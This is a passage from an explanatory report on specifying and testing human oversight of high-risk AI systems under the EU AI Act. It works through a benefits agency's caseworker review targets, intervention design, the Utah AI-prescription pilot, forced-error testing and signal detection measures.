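Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people: 17 computer science students, three software engineers, two quantitative analysts and two early-career researchers. Each wrote requirements for two imagined hospital systems, one that develops treatment plans with a doctor and one that sends messages to discharged patients. They used an ordinary goal-based method for one system and added the gap analysis for the other. The researchers varied which system went with which method. Participants then rated their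 agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements that the new method was better. Two experts scored the requirements without knowing which method had produced them.

| Quality | Participants' agreement that the new method is better | Experts' score, ordinary method | Experts' score, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.33 | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 4.04 | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Traceability of the reasoning process | 4.08 | 3.79 | 3.71 |
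| Feasibility | 3.63 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Traceability in the documents | 4.46 | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Conformance | 4.17 | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| Overall | 4.33 | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The participants were more enthusiastic than the experts. The experts saw clear gains in consistency and in documented links between gaps and requirements, but almost none in completeness. The table apparently helped people organise their requirements more than find new ones. Working with it took only slightly longer, about 31 minutes on average compared with 29 without it.

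The results call for caution because most participants were students, 15 of the 24 had at most two years' experience with software or requirements, and they worked from short descriptions with no colleagues, customers or deadlines. Every statement they rated was worded in favour of the new method, which invites agreement. In the procedure that Mao and colleagues describe, participants also used the new method second, so practice may have helped. Mao and colleagues call their results initial evidence and want trials in real projects. Nobody rated verifiability, which is the biggest omission for a team that needs testable requirements.

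An automated approach has a similar limit. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) evaluates TERE4AI, an open source tool that uses language models to write requirements from the AI Act and a system's documentation. The tool generated 250 requirements for two open source systems, and five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37. The majority considered nearly all of them correct, complete, clear and specific to the system. This could save a team without a lawyer much work. But the experts did not rate whether a tester could verify the requirements, and they judged completeness against the provisions each requirement cited, so a requirement could score well and still be as vague as the Act.

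The tool also needs good documentation. It looks for 44 facts about a system, and it left 38 unknown for one of these two systems and 39 for the other. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had picked a third system, which scored people's risk of welfare fraud, but dropped it because journalists, rather than the provider, had written its documentation.

### How teams handle these requirements

There is little research on what teams do in practice. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts, mainly in Germany, and surveyed 15 practitioners about turning the AI Act into testable requirements. Fourteen of the 15 considered the Act at least rather important, but only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six relied on manual reviews with checklists, tables or wikis,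 and none had automated collecting evidence. Seven spent less than ten hours a month mapping and validating legal duties.

Respondents widely agreed that they lacked a systematic approach, standard metrics and enough cases with known right answers, which a team needs to calculate a detection rate. Some said this work conflicted with daily delivery pressure, and interviewees said organisations often handle it as a best effort. Ten of the 15 would let AI agents draft test cases and acceptance criteria, though most wanted a person to approve the agents' work. Lai and colleagues recruited through their own networks and were exploring interest in such a tool, so their respondents probably care more about the Act than most.

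*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) is a larger study, based on interviews with 26 AI practitioners. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Sixteen participants described leaving fairness out of decisions about performance, usability and deadlines. Twelve reported little or no evaluation of fairness, 11 used ordinary performance measures such as accuracy as a proxy, and only three used explicit fairness measures. Ten said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements.

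High overall accuracy does not show that a system is fair. A system that is right about 95 of 100 applicants could make all five of its mistakes about the ten who use wheelchairs. Yet one interviewee said that a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Another had written a concern as a requirement: "the model shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". This names the groups to compare but still needs a number for "consistently".

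### One requirement at three levels

The agency can now rewrite "Caseworkers can override a refusal" as five requirements.

| Level | Requirement | How to verify it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function check | An override takes effect before the system sends the letter | Override refusals of every type and read the resulting letters | Whether caseworkers override the right cases |
| Function check | The system logs the reason for each override | Look up the log entries | Whether the reasons make sense |
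| Performance measure | Caseworkers correct at least 80% of wrong recommended refusals | Compare their decisions with known right answers | How badly the missed cases hurt people |
| Performance measure | Caseworkers overturn at most 5% of correct recommended refusals | Compare their decisions with known right answers | How much each mistaken grant costs |
| Outcome measure | At most 20 wrong refusals a month reach applicants | Have experienced staff decide a sample of refusals afresh | Whether caseworkers or a better AI system kept the number down |

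The function checks should include overrides made at times when they might fail. If the agency prints its letters every evening, a tester should override a refusal a minute before printing starts, because the screen may show a grant while the refusal letter is already in the print queue. The tester should also try entering a single full stop as the reason in the log, because a system that accepts it would still meet the requirement as written.

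The agency should set the outcome first, because the 80% follows from it. With W wrong recommended refusals a month and a detection rate of d, W × (1 − d) wrong refusals reach applicants. Keeping that number at or below a limit L requires

d ≥ 1 − L/W.

With 100 wrong recommendations and a limit of 20, d must be at least 0.8, and 100 × (1 − 0.8) = 20.

The 80% detection rate is therefore right only while the AI system makes about 100 such mistakes a month. If the supplier halved them to 50, caseworkers could meet the limit by catching 60%. If an update raised them to 300, caseworkers would have to catch more than 93%, which they may not be able to do. The agency should write the figure of 100 mistakes a month into its contract with the supplier and recalculate the required detection rate whenever that figure changes.

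The agency must also specify whether 20 missed cases is an average or a ceiling for every month. The calculation gives an average. If caseworkers have an 80% chance of catching each of 100 wrong refusals, independently of the others, they will miss more than 20 in about 44% of months by chance alone, and an agency that overlooks this may wrongly blame them. To stay at or below 20 in 95% of months, they would need about an 86% chance of catching each one.

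The 5% limit is there because people can also do harm when they intervene, and Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to reduce that risk as well as the risks from AI. The system correctly recommends 1,900 refusals a month, so the limit allows 95 grants to people who don't qualify. Caseworkers who only just met both targets would make 80 justified overrides and 95 mistaken ones, so more than half of their overrides would be wrong. Lowering the limit to 2% would reduce the mistaken ones to 38, but it might also make caseworkers hesitate over doubtful cases and let more wrong refusals through.

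A performance requirement should also state the conditions under which it applies, as recommended in SEBoK's *Stakeholder Requirements Definition*, a guide for systems engineers. At the agency, the most important condition is the caseload. Caseworkers who catch 80% of wrong refusals when they review eight cases a day may catch a far smaller share when they have to review fifteen because colleagues are ill. The requirement should therefore specify the normal caseload, and testers have to reproduce that caseload when they check the 80% figure.

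### Who should set the 20

The agency has to choose a limit before the formula can convert it into a detection rate. A limit of 10 would require caseworkers to catch 90% of wrong refusals, and a limit of 40 only 60%. Choosing between them means deciding how many people may wrongly go without money so that the agency can spend less on reviews and answer other applicants sooner. This is a value judgement, because two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a delay or a higher budget. In setting the limit, the agency decides for itself what "sufficiently" means in Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight.

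How someone presents the number can influence the choice. Twenty people a month is 240 a year and a fifth of everyone the system wrongly recommended refusing, but it sounds negligible when given as 0.2% of applications.

Engineers should explain how much staff and time each limit would require, but they have no special authority to say how much hardship is acceptable. The supplier has an interest in a loose limit, which makes its product easier to sell. The head of the agency, who answers to the government and the public for wrong refusals, should decide. The head should consult caseworkers and organisations that represent applicants before setting the limit, then publish it with the reasons.

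In practice, technical staff often make these choices. Nine of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said that technical and domain experts interpreted fairness requirements, while four mentioned managers and other leaders. If nobody senior is willing to decide yet, the engineers can write "to be determined" in place of the number, with a name and a date beside it, so that nobody later mistakes an invented number for policy.

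The limit applies to the process and gives the agency no right to refuse those 20 people. Each of them still qualifies for the benefit, and the agency has to correct the refusal when it discovers the mistake.

### Whether numbers falsify these qualities

One of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees called fairness "more of an ethical term" and had no measure for it. Many people feel the same about oversight and agency, and they have good arguments. Caseworkers under pressure to reach 80% could concentrate on simple cases and neglect complicated ones, such as those of people with irregular incomes. Their agency would then meet its target while the same kind of applicant lost out every month. A number can also replace the idea it was meant to represent, as it did for the interviewee who equated fairness with 80% accuracy.

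For some qualities, more is not always better. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 warns that functional adaptability, a system's ability to learn from data and from its own earlier actions, does not fit a simple scale from bad to good. A system that learns from its own choices may make unhelpful results more likely. The same is true of the override rate, since both very low and very high rates can be signs of trouble.

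The usual reply is that a team under pressure first drops whatever nobody measures. The interviewee who had no measure of fairness also said there had been no trade-off to make, because "we didn't have a requirement for fairness". Another said that fairness would lose priority unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement. Sixteen of the 26 interviewees put functional features ahead of fairness. If a quality has no test that can fail, a project manager with a deadline can ignore it without anyone noticing.

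The interviews only partly support this reply, because they show what often happens when nobody has written a requirement but don't compare projects with numerical targets to projects with requirements in words. Four interviewees treated fairness as a core value, and some of them would extend a deadline for it. A team member's conviction can apparently protect a quality too, but the team loses that protection when that person leaves.

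The case for numbers is still stronger for oversight, because people can see a bad number and argue about it. An applicants' organisation can object that 20 is too many, or that the 80% figure doesn't show what happens to people with irregular incomes. If the agency promises only "meaningful" oversight, the organisation has to argue about what "meaningful" means before it can challenge the refusals.

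The agency can also limit the distortion by adding requirements that can be verified but are not rates. It could require that representatives of applicants meet every three months to read ten missed refusals in full, and that they receive a written answer to their criticisms. An auditor can easily check that the meeting took place and that the answer exists. Even in a quarter when the agency met all its targets, the representatives might notice that eight of the ten applicants had irregular incomes.

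## Designing who oversees, when, and with what power to intervene

The agency has set targets for its caseworkers, such as correcting at least 80% of the refusals that the system wrongly recommends. Whether caseworkers can meet these targets depends on when they see a case, what they can do about it, how much time they get, and who watches the system as a whole.

### Before, during or after the decision

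People can approve each output before it takes effect, supervise a running system and step in, or review its results later. Europe has two partly overlapping sets of labels for these options.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), distinguishes three levels in a non-binding guide to Article 14. AESIA expects there to be a human *in command* in every case, who has ultimate responsibility for the system and makes the critical decisions about it. A human *in the loop* intervenes in every action before it takes effect. A human *on the loop* intervenes after the system has acted, when somebody may need to reverse the result. Many engineers use "on the loop" for live supervision instead, so a supplier and an agency could agree on the phrase but expect different things. It is safer for a specification to state when the person acts.

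The draft European standard prEN 18229-3, which has no legal force yet, uses other categories. Its public contents list, published by CEN-CENELEC, has headings for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these headings mentions approval before each action, although a separate part on remote biometric identification covers preventing "unreviewed identification outputs".

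| When people act | AESIA's level | Category in the draft standard | What favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | In the loop | None by that name | Mistakes are hard to undo and the decision can wait |
| While the system runs | None by that name | Continuous monitoring, alert-triggered intervention | Harm develops slowly enough for someone to react |
| Afterwards | On the loop | Retrospective review | People can undo mistakes, and there are too many actions to approve each one |

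AESIA usually recommends human approval before a decision takes effect for high-risk systems, even when they handle many cases, because a later reviewer may not be able to undo the damage to someone's rights. In one of its examples, a public official examines families' applications for aid one by one. The benefits agency reviews only recommended refusals this way. Reviewing all 10,000 monthly applications at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, or 139 per caseworker, leaving almost no time for other work. Skipping the recommended grants is defensible while they are all correct, but nobody would notice if that changed, so the agency should at least check some of them afterwards.

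Live supervision works only if the overseer can notice a problem, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs. The agency prints its letters every evening, so a faulty update at nine in the morning leaves several hours to stop the refusals. That is enough time unless the only person authorized to stop them is away until the next day. Long periods of watching are also difficult because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens.

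Alerts save people from having to watch a system constantly, but they reveal only the problems they were designed to detect. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an AI system scores recorded job interviews, and a warning tool checks the sound quality and counts errors in the transcript. This helps a hiring manager spot applicants whose answers the system may have transcribed incorrectly. The tool would not flag an applicant who had a clear recording but an unfairly low score.

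Another kind of alert uses the system's uncertainty. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people and the system together made more accurate decisions this way.

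The technique would have drawbacks for the agency. Because there are only two possible answers, a one-answer set that omits the correct answer must contain the wrong one, and the system would act on it without a caseworker seeing the case. A 99% probability of including the correct answer would allow up to 100 such mistakes in 10,000 applications, as many as the system makes now. The guarantee is also an average over all applicants, so the mistakes could still fall mostly on people with irregular incomes.

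### When nobody could react in time

The timing of oversight depends on the product, as two insulin pumps show. In AESIA's example, a doctor checks each proposed dose before the patient takes it. Gaube and colleagues describe a pump that adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself, even while the user sleeps. No doctor can approve adjustments throughout the night, and an alarm may not wake the user in time.

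For systems like this, people have to exercise control in advance. According to the German engineering association VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. On a pump, this could be a maximum hourly dose that a clinician sets and the software cannot exceed. Gaube and colleagues also suggest guardrails before deployment for systems of several interacting AI models, since real-time oversight of them may be infeasible. The draft standard also has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

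Such a limit protects only against dangers that somebody foresaw. An hourly maximum prevents a single large overdose, but the pump could still give slightly too much every hour until morning, so it also needs a limit on the total. Engineers must test these limits before anyone uses the pump, and clinicians must check afterwards from its records whether the limits were right. If no set of limits makes the risk acceptable, the person in command should decide not to automate the task.

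### Four ways to intervene

The draft standard has clauses on four interventions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The first three terms also appear in Article 14. In their ordinary sense, they refer to different situations that need different engineering.

To *disregard* an output is to decide without it. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring manager who does this when a bad recording makes the score unreliable, and assesses the applicant independently. An independent assessment is harder for someone who has already seen a score of 20 out of 100. An interface could help by hiding the score until the manager has watched the interview.

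To *override* an output is to replace it before it takes effect, as when a caseworker enters a grant where the system recommended a refusal. Every later step, including the print queue, must then use the caseworker's decision.

*Reversing* an output means undoing it after it has taken effect. If the refusal letter has already gone out, the agency has to withdraw it, pay what it owes and tell the applicant, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Reversal also depends on good records. AESIA expects the system to record both the action it proposed or carried out and the one the responsible person finally chose. After a faulty update, the agency would need these records, and the software version behind each decision, to find everyone it had wrongly refused.

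A *transition to a safe state* affects the whole system, and switching everything off may be the most dangerous way to make it. Gaube and colleagues point out that aircraft in flight "cannot be parked or paused". Many air traffic organisations therefore keep a basic backup system with just enough functions for all aircraft to land safely. With an insulin pump, stopping the automatic adjustments and returning to manual control can be safe, but cutting off the insulin can make the user seriously ill.

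AESIA wants every system to have a way to be deactivated immediately, and expects a business continuity plan for restoring the process it supported. Since the benefits agency could not decide every application by hand, its plan should let it stop only the affected part of the system. If an update causes the system to misread the income of self-employed people, the agency could suspend recommendations for them, decide those cases by hand, and let everyone else's application continue. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, the clinical lead similarly suspends an AI tool only for the affected conditions.

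The agency also has to decide in advance who may order each kind of stop. A caseworker who sees three strange refusal letters in one morning should be able to hold them immediately. Suspending all refusals affects thousands of people, so it may need a more senior person, but someone with that authority has to be reachable whenever the system is running.

### Who oversees

Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people monitor individual outputs and correct them before they cause harm. In the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many outputs and change the system, the task or the organisation. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations. The layers are roles, so one person may fill several.

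At the agency, caseworkers form the real-time layer, an analyst could take on the systemic layer, and a compliance officer could take on the third. Caseworkers would miss some problems even if they corrected every case perfectly. Suppose an update causes the system to wrongly recommend refusing 24 seasonal workers a month. Each of the 12 caseworkers would see an average of two such errors among about 167 reviews, and might correct both without noticing a pattern. An analyst who compared overrides by type of income would see the cluster, but usually too late to stop a particular letter.

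People in different layers therefore need a way to contact each other. A caseworker should be able to report a suspicious pattern to the analyst, and the analyst should be able to warn all caseworkers the same day. Adding people can weaken oversight, however, if each assumes that someone else is checking. In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two officially designated overseers and concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

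Appointing someone as an overseer does not make them effective. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the agency could fail to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that makes a real difference to the risk | A manager routinely restores the refusals that caseworkers override |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | The screen gives a reason for the refusal but hides the payslip behind it |
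| Self-control | The freedom and attention to choose an action and carry it out | Caseworkers review cases for five hours without a break |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | The agency pays a bonus for the number of cases closed |

Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a broken stop button. The routinely restored refusals in the table are another example. A function check that ended at the caseworker's screen would miss them.

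The claim that these conditions are sufficient is partly true by definition, because Sterz and colleagues count an overseer's knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve the relevant objectives. The list therefore cannot be used to predict how many wrong refusals a caseworker will catch, but it is more useful for finding out what went wrong. In April, the agency's caseworkers let every wrong refusal through. More training might have helped if they did not understand the system's errors, but not if they were exhausted or expected their manager to undo every override.

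The conditions also affect who deserves blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an agency that withholds one of them cannot fairly hold the caseworker to account. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than those with a choice. These results concern how people felt, and do not show that they would have overseen the drone less carefully. Still, caseworkers could plausibly stop looking for errors once they learned that their decisions made no difference.

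### A job that people can do

Overseers also have to cope with the work day after day. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Afterwards they discussed what had helped or hindered them and built paper models of a better interface.

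Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They soon found this unachievable, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. Concentrating on answers with no marks or full marks, or on students who had narrowly failed, seemed more promising. One participant looked for students who might fail because of a mistake by the system, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another concentrated on answers with full marks, and felt bad about taking marks away.

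The participants wanted to know exactly what their role was, where the system was strong or weak, and how their work made a difference. They also wanted contact with other overseers, and one group proposed a shared board for odd or funny answers. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests because the buttons drew them back into marking everything.

The agency could adopt much of this. It could sort cases by how close the applicant's income is to the limit, tell caseworkers how many people received money because of their corrections, and set aside half an hour a week to discuss unusual cases. It should still have caseworkers decide each case, because it wants a caseworker to review every recommended refusal. People who must check everything need enough time for the job to be manageable.

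Some of the participants' wishes could also make oversight worse. Two groups wanted the AI to have a human or animal character, which Faas and colleagues warn may increase bias and over-reliance. The workshops were small, the participants were students and researchers, and none was reviewing decisions about someone's income. The study is about experiences and preferences, so it cannot show which interface would help people catch more errors.

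### How long a review takes

The agency allows ten minutes for each review. For 2,000 recommended refusals a month, that adds up to

2,000 × 10 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours.

Each of the 12 caseworkers spends about 28 hours a month on reviews, or 80 minutes on a day with eight cases. A manager looking for savings might propose cutting each review from ten minutes to three, which would reduce the team's monthly total to 100 hours and free 233 hours for other work. The cut would also affect which steps of a review a caseworker can complete.

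| Step | Ten-minute review | Three-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application, the recommendation and its reasons | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Compare the reasons with the payslips and other documents | 4 minutes | None |
| Check whether an exception applies | 2 minutes | None |
| Decide and record the reason | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

In three minutes, a caseworker can judge only whether the system's explanation sounds plausible. If the system has counted a one-off payment as salary, the explanation will still sound plausible, and the mistake will be visible only in the documents. The caseworker can still override the system, which is causal power in Sterz and colleagues' sense, but no longer knows enough to use that power well.

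A short time allowance per case also discourages overriding. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it requires opening the documents and writing down a reason. If that takes 15 minutes, a caseworker with a target of three minutes per case falls four cases behind with every override. This would reward caseworkers for agreeing with the system, whatever the agency told them in training.

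Suppose a trial showed that caseworkers caught 80% of wrong refusals when they had ten minutes per case, but 40% when they had three. Cutting the time to three minutes would raise the number of people wrongly refused from 20 a month to 60. The agency would save 233 hours a month, but that is just under six hours for each additional person wrongly refused, which makes the saving look much less attractive than it does in a budget.

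If the agency really had only 100 hours, caseworkers could instead spend the full ten minutes on each of 600 doubtful refusals flagged by an alert. These might include 80 of the 100 wrong ones. At a detection rate of 80%, caseworkers would catch 64, leaving 36 wrong refusals. That is better than 60 but still above the agency's limit of 20, which the 20 wrong refusals that were not flagged would reach on their own.

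Ten minutes is an average, and the agency should not impose it as a limit on each case. A simple application may take four minutes to review, while one from someone with three part-time jobs may take half an hour. A fixed limit would force caseworkers to cut short the reviews where errors are hardest to find. The agency also needs a rule for days when several caseworkers are ill. It could hold back letters until someone has time to review them fully, although this would delay decisions. The draft standard has a clause on "overload and conflict", so auditors may eventually ask for such a rule.

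### Reducing oversight in steps

An organisation can start with close oversight and loosen it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments from a short list. The company announced the state's authorisation on 5 October 2026, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that doctors reduce their involvement in three stages.

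| Patients | What the doctor does | Corresponding level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | In the loop |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | On the loop, in AESIA's sense |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | On the loop, for the sample only |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months from launch. The state relaxes certain rules for the company but does not endorse its technology.

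Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on clinical AI that Utah officials published in November. Under the draft, a review counts as meaningful only if a licensed health professional has assessed what the AI produced for that particular person before the patient receives it. The pilot would meet that definition only in its first stage, before the change at the 101st patient.

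A number of patients is a simple threshold, but what matters is how many mistakes the doctors found among them. Even a perfect record proves less than one might expect. If a share p of prescriptions is harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful ones among n independent patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a perfect record still leaves plausible, which is approximately

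p = 3/n.

After 100 patients without a harmful prescription, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. To be similarly confident that it is below 0.1%, doctors would need about 3,000 patients without a harmful prescription.

Rare groups need separate attention because a small sample can miss them. If one patient in 100 has a condition that makes a common cream unsuitable, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it. Utah's earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions partly accounted for such differences by reviewing each class of drugs separately, so a good record with one class would not count as evidence about another. A doctor had to review the first 250 renewals in each class, and then about 10% of prescriptions at random, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even if all 250 renewals in a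 class were correct, an error rate of 1.2% would still be plausible.

Doctors should keep approving each prescription until they have found few enough mistakes to rule out an unacceptable error rate, and should stop only if they can still correct any mistake in time. A patient can stop using an unsuitable cream after a doctor calls the next day, so later review is more reasonable for the cream than for a drug that can do lasting damage in a single dose. The approvals count as evidence only if the doctors would have noticed an error, which a test with deliberately wrong prescriptions could show. Some side effects take weeks to appear, so the decision should wait until the first patients have had time to report them.

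Moving to a weekly sample needs further evidence, because doctors would then never see most prescriptions. The company would have to show that the low error rate holds for different groups of patients, and that people with a bad reaction can quickly reach someone who can change the treatment. It would also need a rule for returning to closer review, for example after a harmful prescription, a new product on the list or a major update to the AI model. Without that rule, the company could use evidence about an old version of the model to justify light oversight of a new one.

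Someone who does not profit from the savings should judge this evidence. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot. State officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Agreeing on the required evidence before a pilot starts makes disputes like this more specific.

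The benefits agency can calculate whether it could afford a similar step. If caseworkers review a randomly chosen share s of the recommended refusals and catch a share d of the wrong ones they see, then W × (1 − s × d) of W wrong refusals reach applicants. To stay within a limit L, the agency needs

s × d ≥ 1 − L/W.

With 100 wrong refusals a month, a limit of 20 uncaught and a detection rate of 80%, s has to be 1, so caseworkers must review everything. If the supplier halved the errors to 50, caseworkers could review three quarters. At 25 errors, reviewing a quarter would be enough on average.

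The formula counts a refusal that no person has reviewed the same as any other, but data protection law restricts solely automated decisions. Before reducing its reviews, the agency would need a legal basis for unreviewed refusals as well as a better AI system.

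## Testing whether oversight works

The benefits agency needs its caseworkers to correct at least 80% of wrongly recommended refusals so that no more than about 20 a month reach applicants. So far it has assumed that they can.

Governments have often made the same assumption. In 2021 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people seem unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty and controversial algorithms. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) described a human in the loop as the safeguard that US policymakers were quickly adopting by default. European regulators have become more cautious. EDPS (2025) warned that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person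 to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

Green's conclusion is about people and algorithms in general, and the experimental evidence is more mixed than it suggests. The agency can measure how many errors its own caseworkers catch, so it doesn't have to settle the general question.

### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to establish whether overseers have been told about their tendency to trust AI outputs too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In the second, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

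| | Checklist | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What it costs | An auditor's time and access to records | Overseers' time, cases with known right answers, and someone who can design a study |
| What a good result proves | The features, training and instructions exist | These overseers caught a certain share of errors under these conditions |
| What it misses | Whether anyone catches errors | Other overseers, later versions of the system, and errors unlike those in the test |

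A checklist takes little effort to use and quickly reveals that something is missing, but it is harder to tell when the list itself is complete. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that an auditor could keep adding ever more detailed items, such as the skills an overseer must have or the longest time anyone may spend on oversight. The agency would have passed all three sample questions in April, even though its caseworkers let every wrong refusal through that month.

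An experiment would have exposed that failure, but experiments take far more work. The agency would need help from someone trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and could not assume that results from another office apply to its own. It would also have to decide whether to repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. Comparing several ways of explaining the system's outputs could require several studies. A small company without a compliance department may not be able to afford any of this.

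Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the checklist with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That condition is too weak for the agency, because its checklist would have given a clear result in April and so would not have triggered an experiment. It makes more sense to start with the checklist and then run an experiment even if every answer was yes. The checklist comes first because there is no point in measuring caseworkers whose overrides never reach the print queue.

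### Planting known errors

Spain's AI agency, AESIA, recommends in its guide a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that an organisation can see how people respond. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and for training. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. The deployer should score all three steps, because a caseworker who overturns a wrong refusal for an unrelated reason may just have been lucky.

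AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could affect a real decision. If a caseworker missed the error, someone who qualifies for the benefit would be refused it. The benefits agency should therefore run the test on copies of closed applications, with the screens and documents that caseworkers normally use.

Finding realistic errors is harder than building the mode. The agency could collect wrong refusals that appeals or quality checks uncovered, such as cases where the system counted a one-off payment as salary. But somebody found all of these errors, and the ones nobody noticed may be harder to spot, so caseworkers will probably do better in the test than in their daily work.

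The agency also needs to be sure of the right answer to each test case. Two experienced colleagues can decide each case independently, without seeing the system's recommendation. If they disagree, the agency should keep the case and report it separately, because removing doubtful cases would make the test easier than the job.

The test should use the actual caseworkers, with their normal eight cases a day, an average of ten minutes for each, and the usual phone calls in between. Testing volunteers in a quiet room would show only what is possible under ideal conditions. To find out what happens when colleagues are ill, the agency can add a round with fifteen cases a day. Caseworkers should know that a test is taking place and that nobody will use the results against them, but not how many errors the test contains.

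Most of the test cases should be correct refusals, so that the test also measures false overrides.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose the agency runs a large test with the same mix of cases as a normal month, and gets this result.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommended refusals | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct recommended refusals | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |

The detection rate, H, is 60/100 = 0.60, below the 80% target, and the false override rate, F, is 95/1,900 = 0.05. In a month like this, 40 wrong refusals would reach applicants, twice the agency's limit, and caseworkers would undo 95 correct ones.

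These two rates depend on how well caseworkers can tell wrong refusals from correct ones and on how willing they are to override. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two factors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

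The theory assumes that each case gives the caseworker a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. On average the impression is stronger for wrong refusals, but the two kinds overlap. The caseworker overrides when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold:

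d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. A rate of 50% gives zero, higher rates give positive numbers and lower rates give negative ones. Here z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so

d′ = 0.253 + 1.645 ≈ 1.90

c = −(0.253 − 1.645) / 2 ≈ 0.70.

Someone who could not tell wrong refusals from correct ones would have a d′ of zero. A criterion of zero means the threshold lies midway between the two averages, and a positive criterion means caseworkers need a stronger impression before they override.

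The two numbers help the agency choose a remedy. If a manager told caseworkers to override more often and their d′ stayed at 1.90, they would reach a detection rate of 80% only by letting the false override rate rise to about 14.5%, or roughly 275 mistaken grants a month. To meet both targets, 80% detection and 5% false overrides, they need a d′ of about 2.49. This means they have to get better at telling the cases apart, perhaps with more time or with the payslip next to the system's reasons. If d′ were already high and c were the problem, the agency should look for whatever discourages overriding, such as a manager who keeps reversing the caseworkers' decisions.

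A positive criterion is not necessarily a fault. There are 19 correct refusals for every wrong one, so some reluctance to override is sensible. If a wrong refusal is R times as bad as a mistaken grant, the criterion that does the least harm is

c = ln(19/R) / d′.

With a d′ of 1.90, a criterion of 0.70 is right for an agency that considers a wrong refusal about five times as bad as a wrong grant. If the agency's head considers a wrong refusal ten times as bad, caseworkers should override more readily than they do now.

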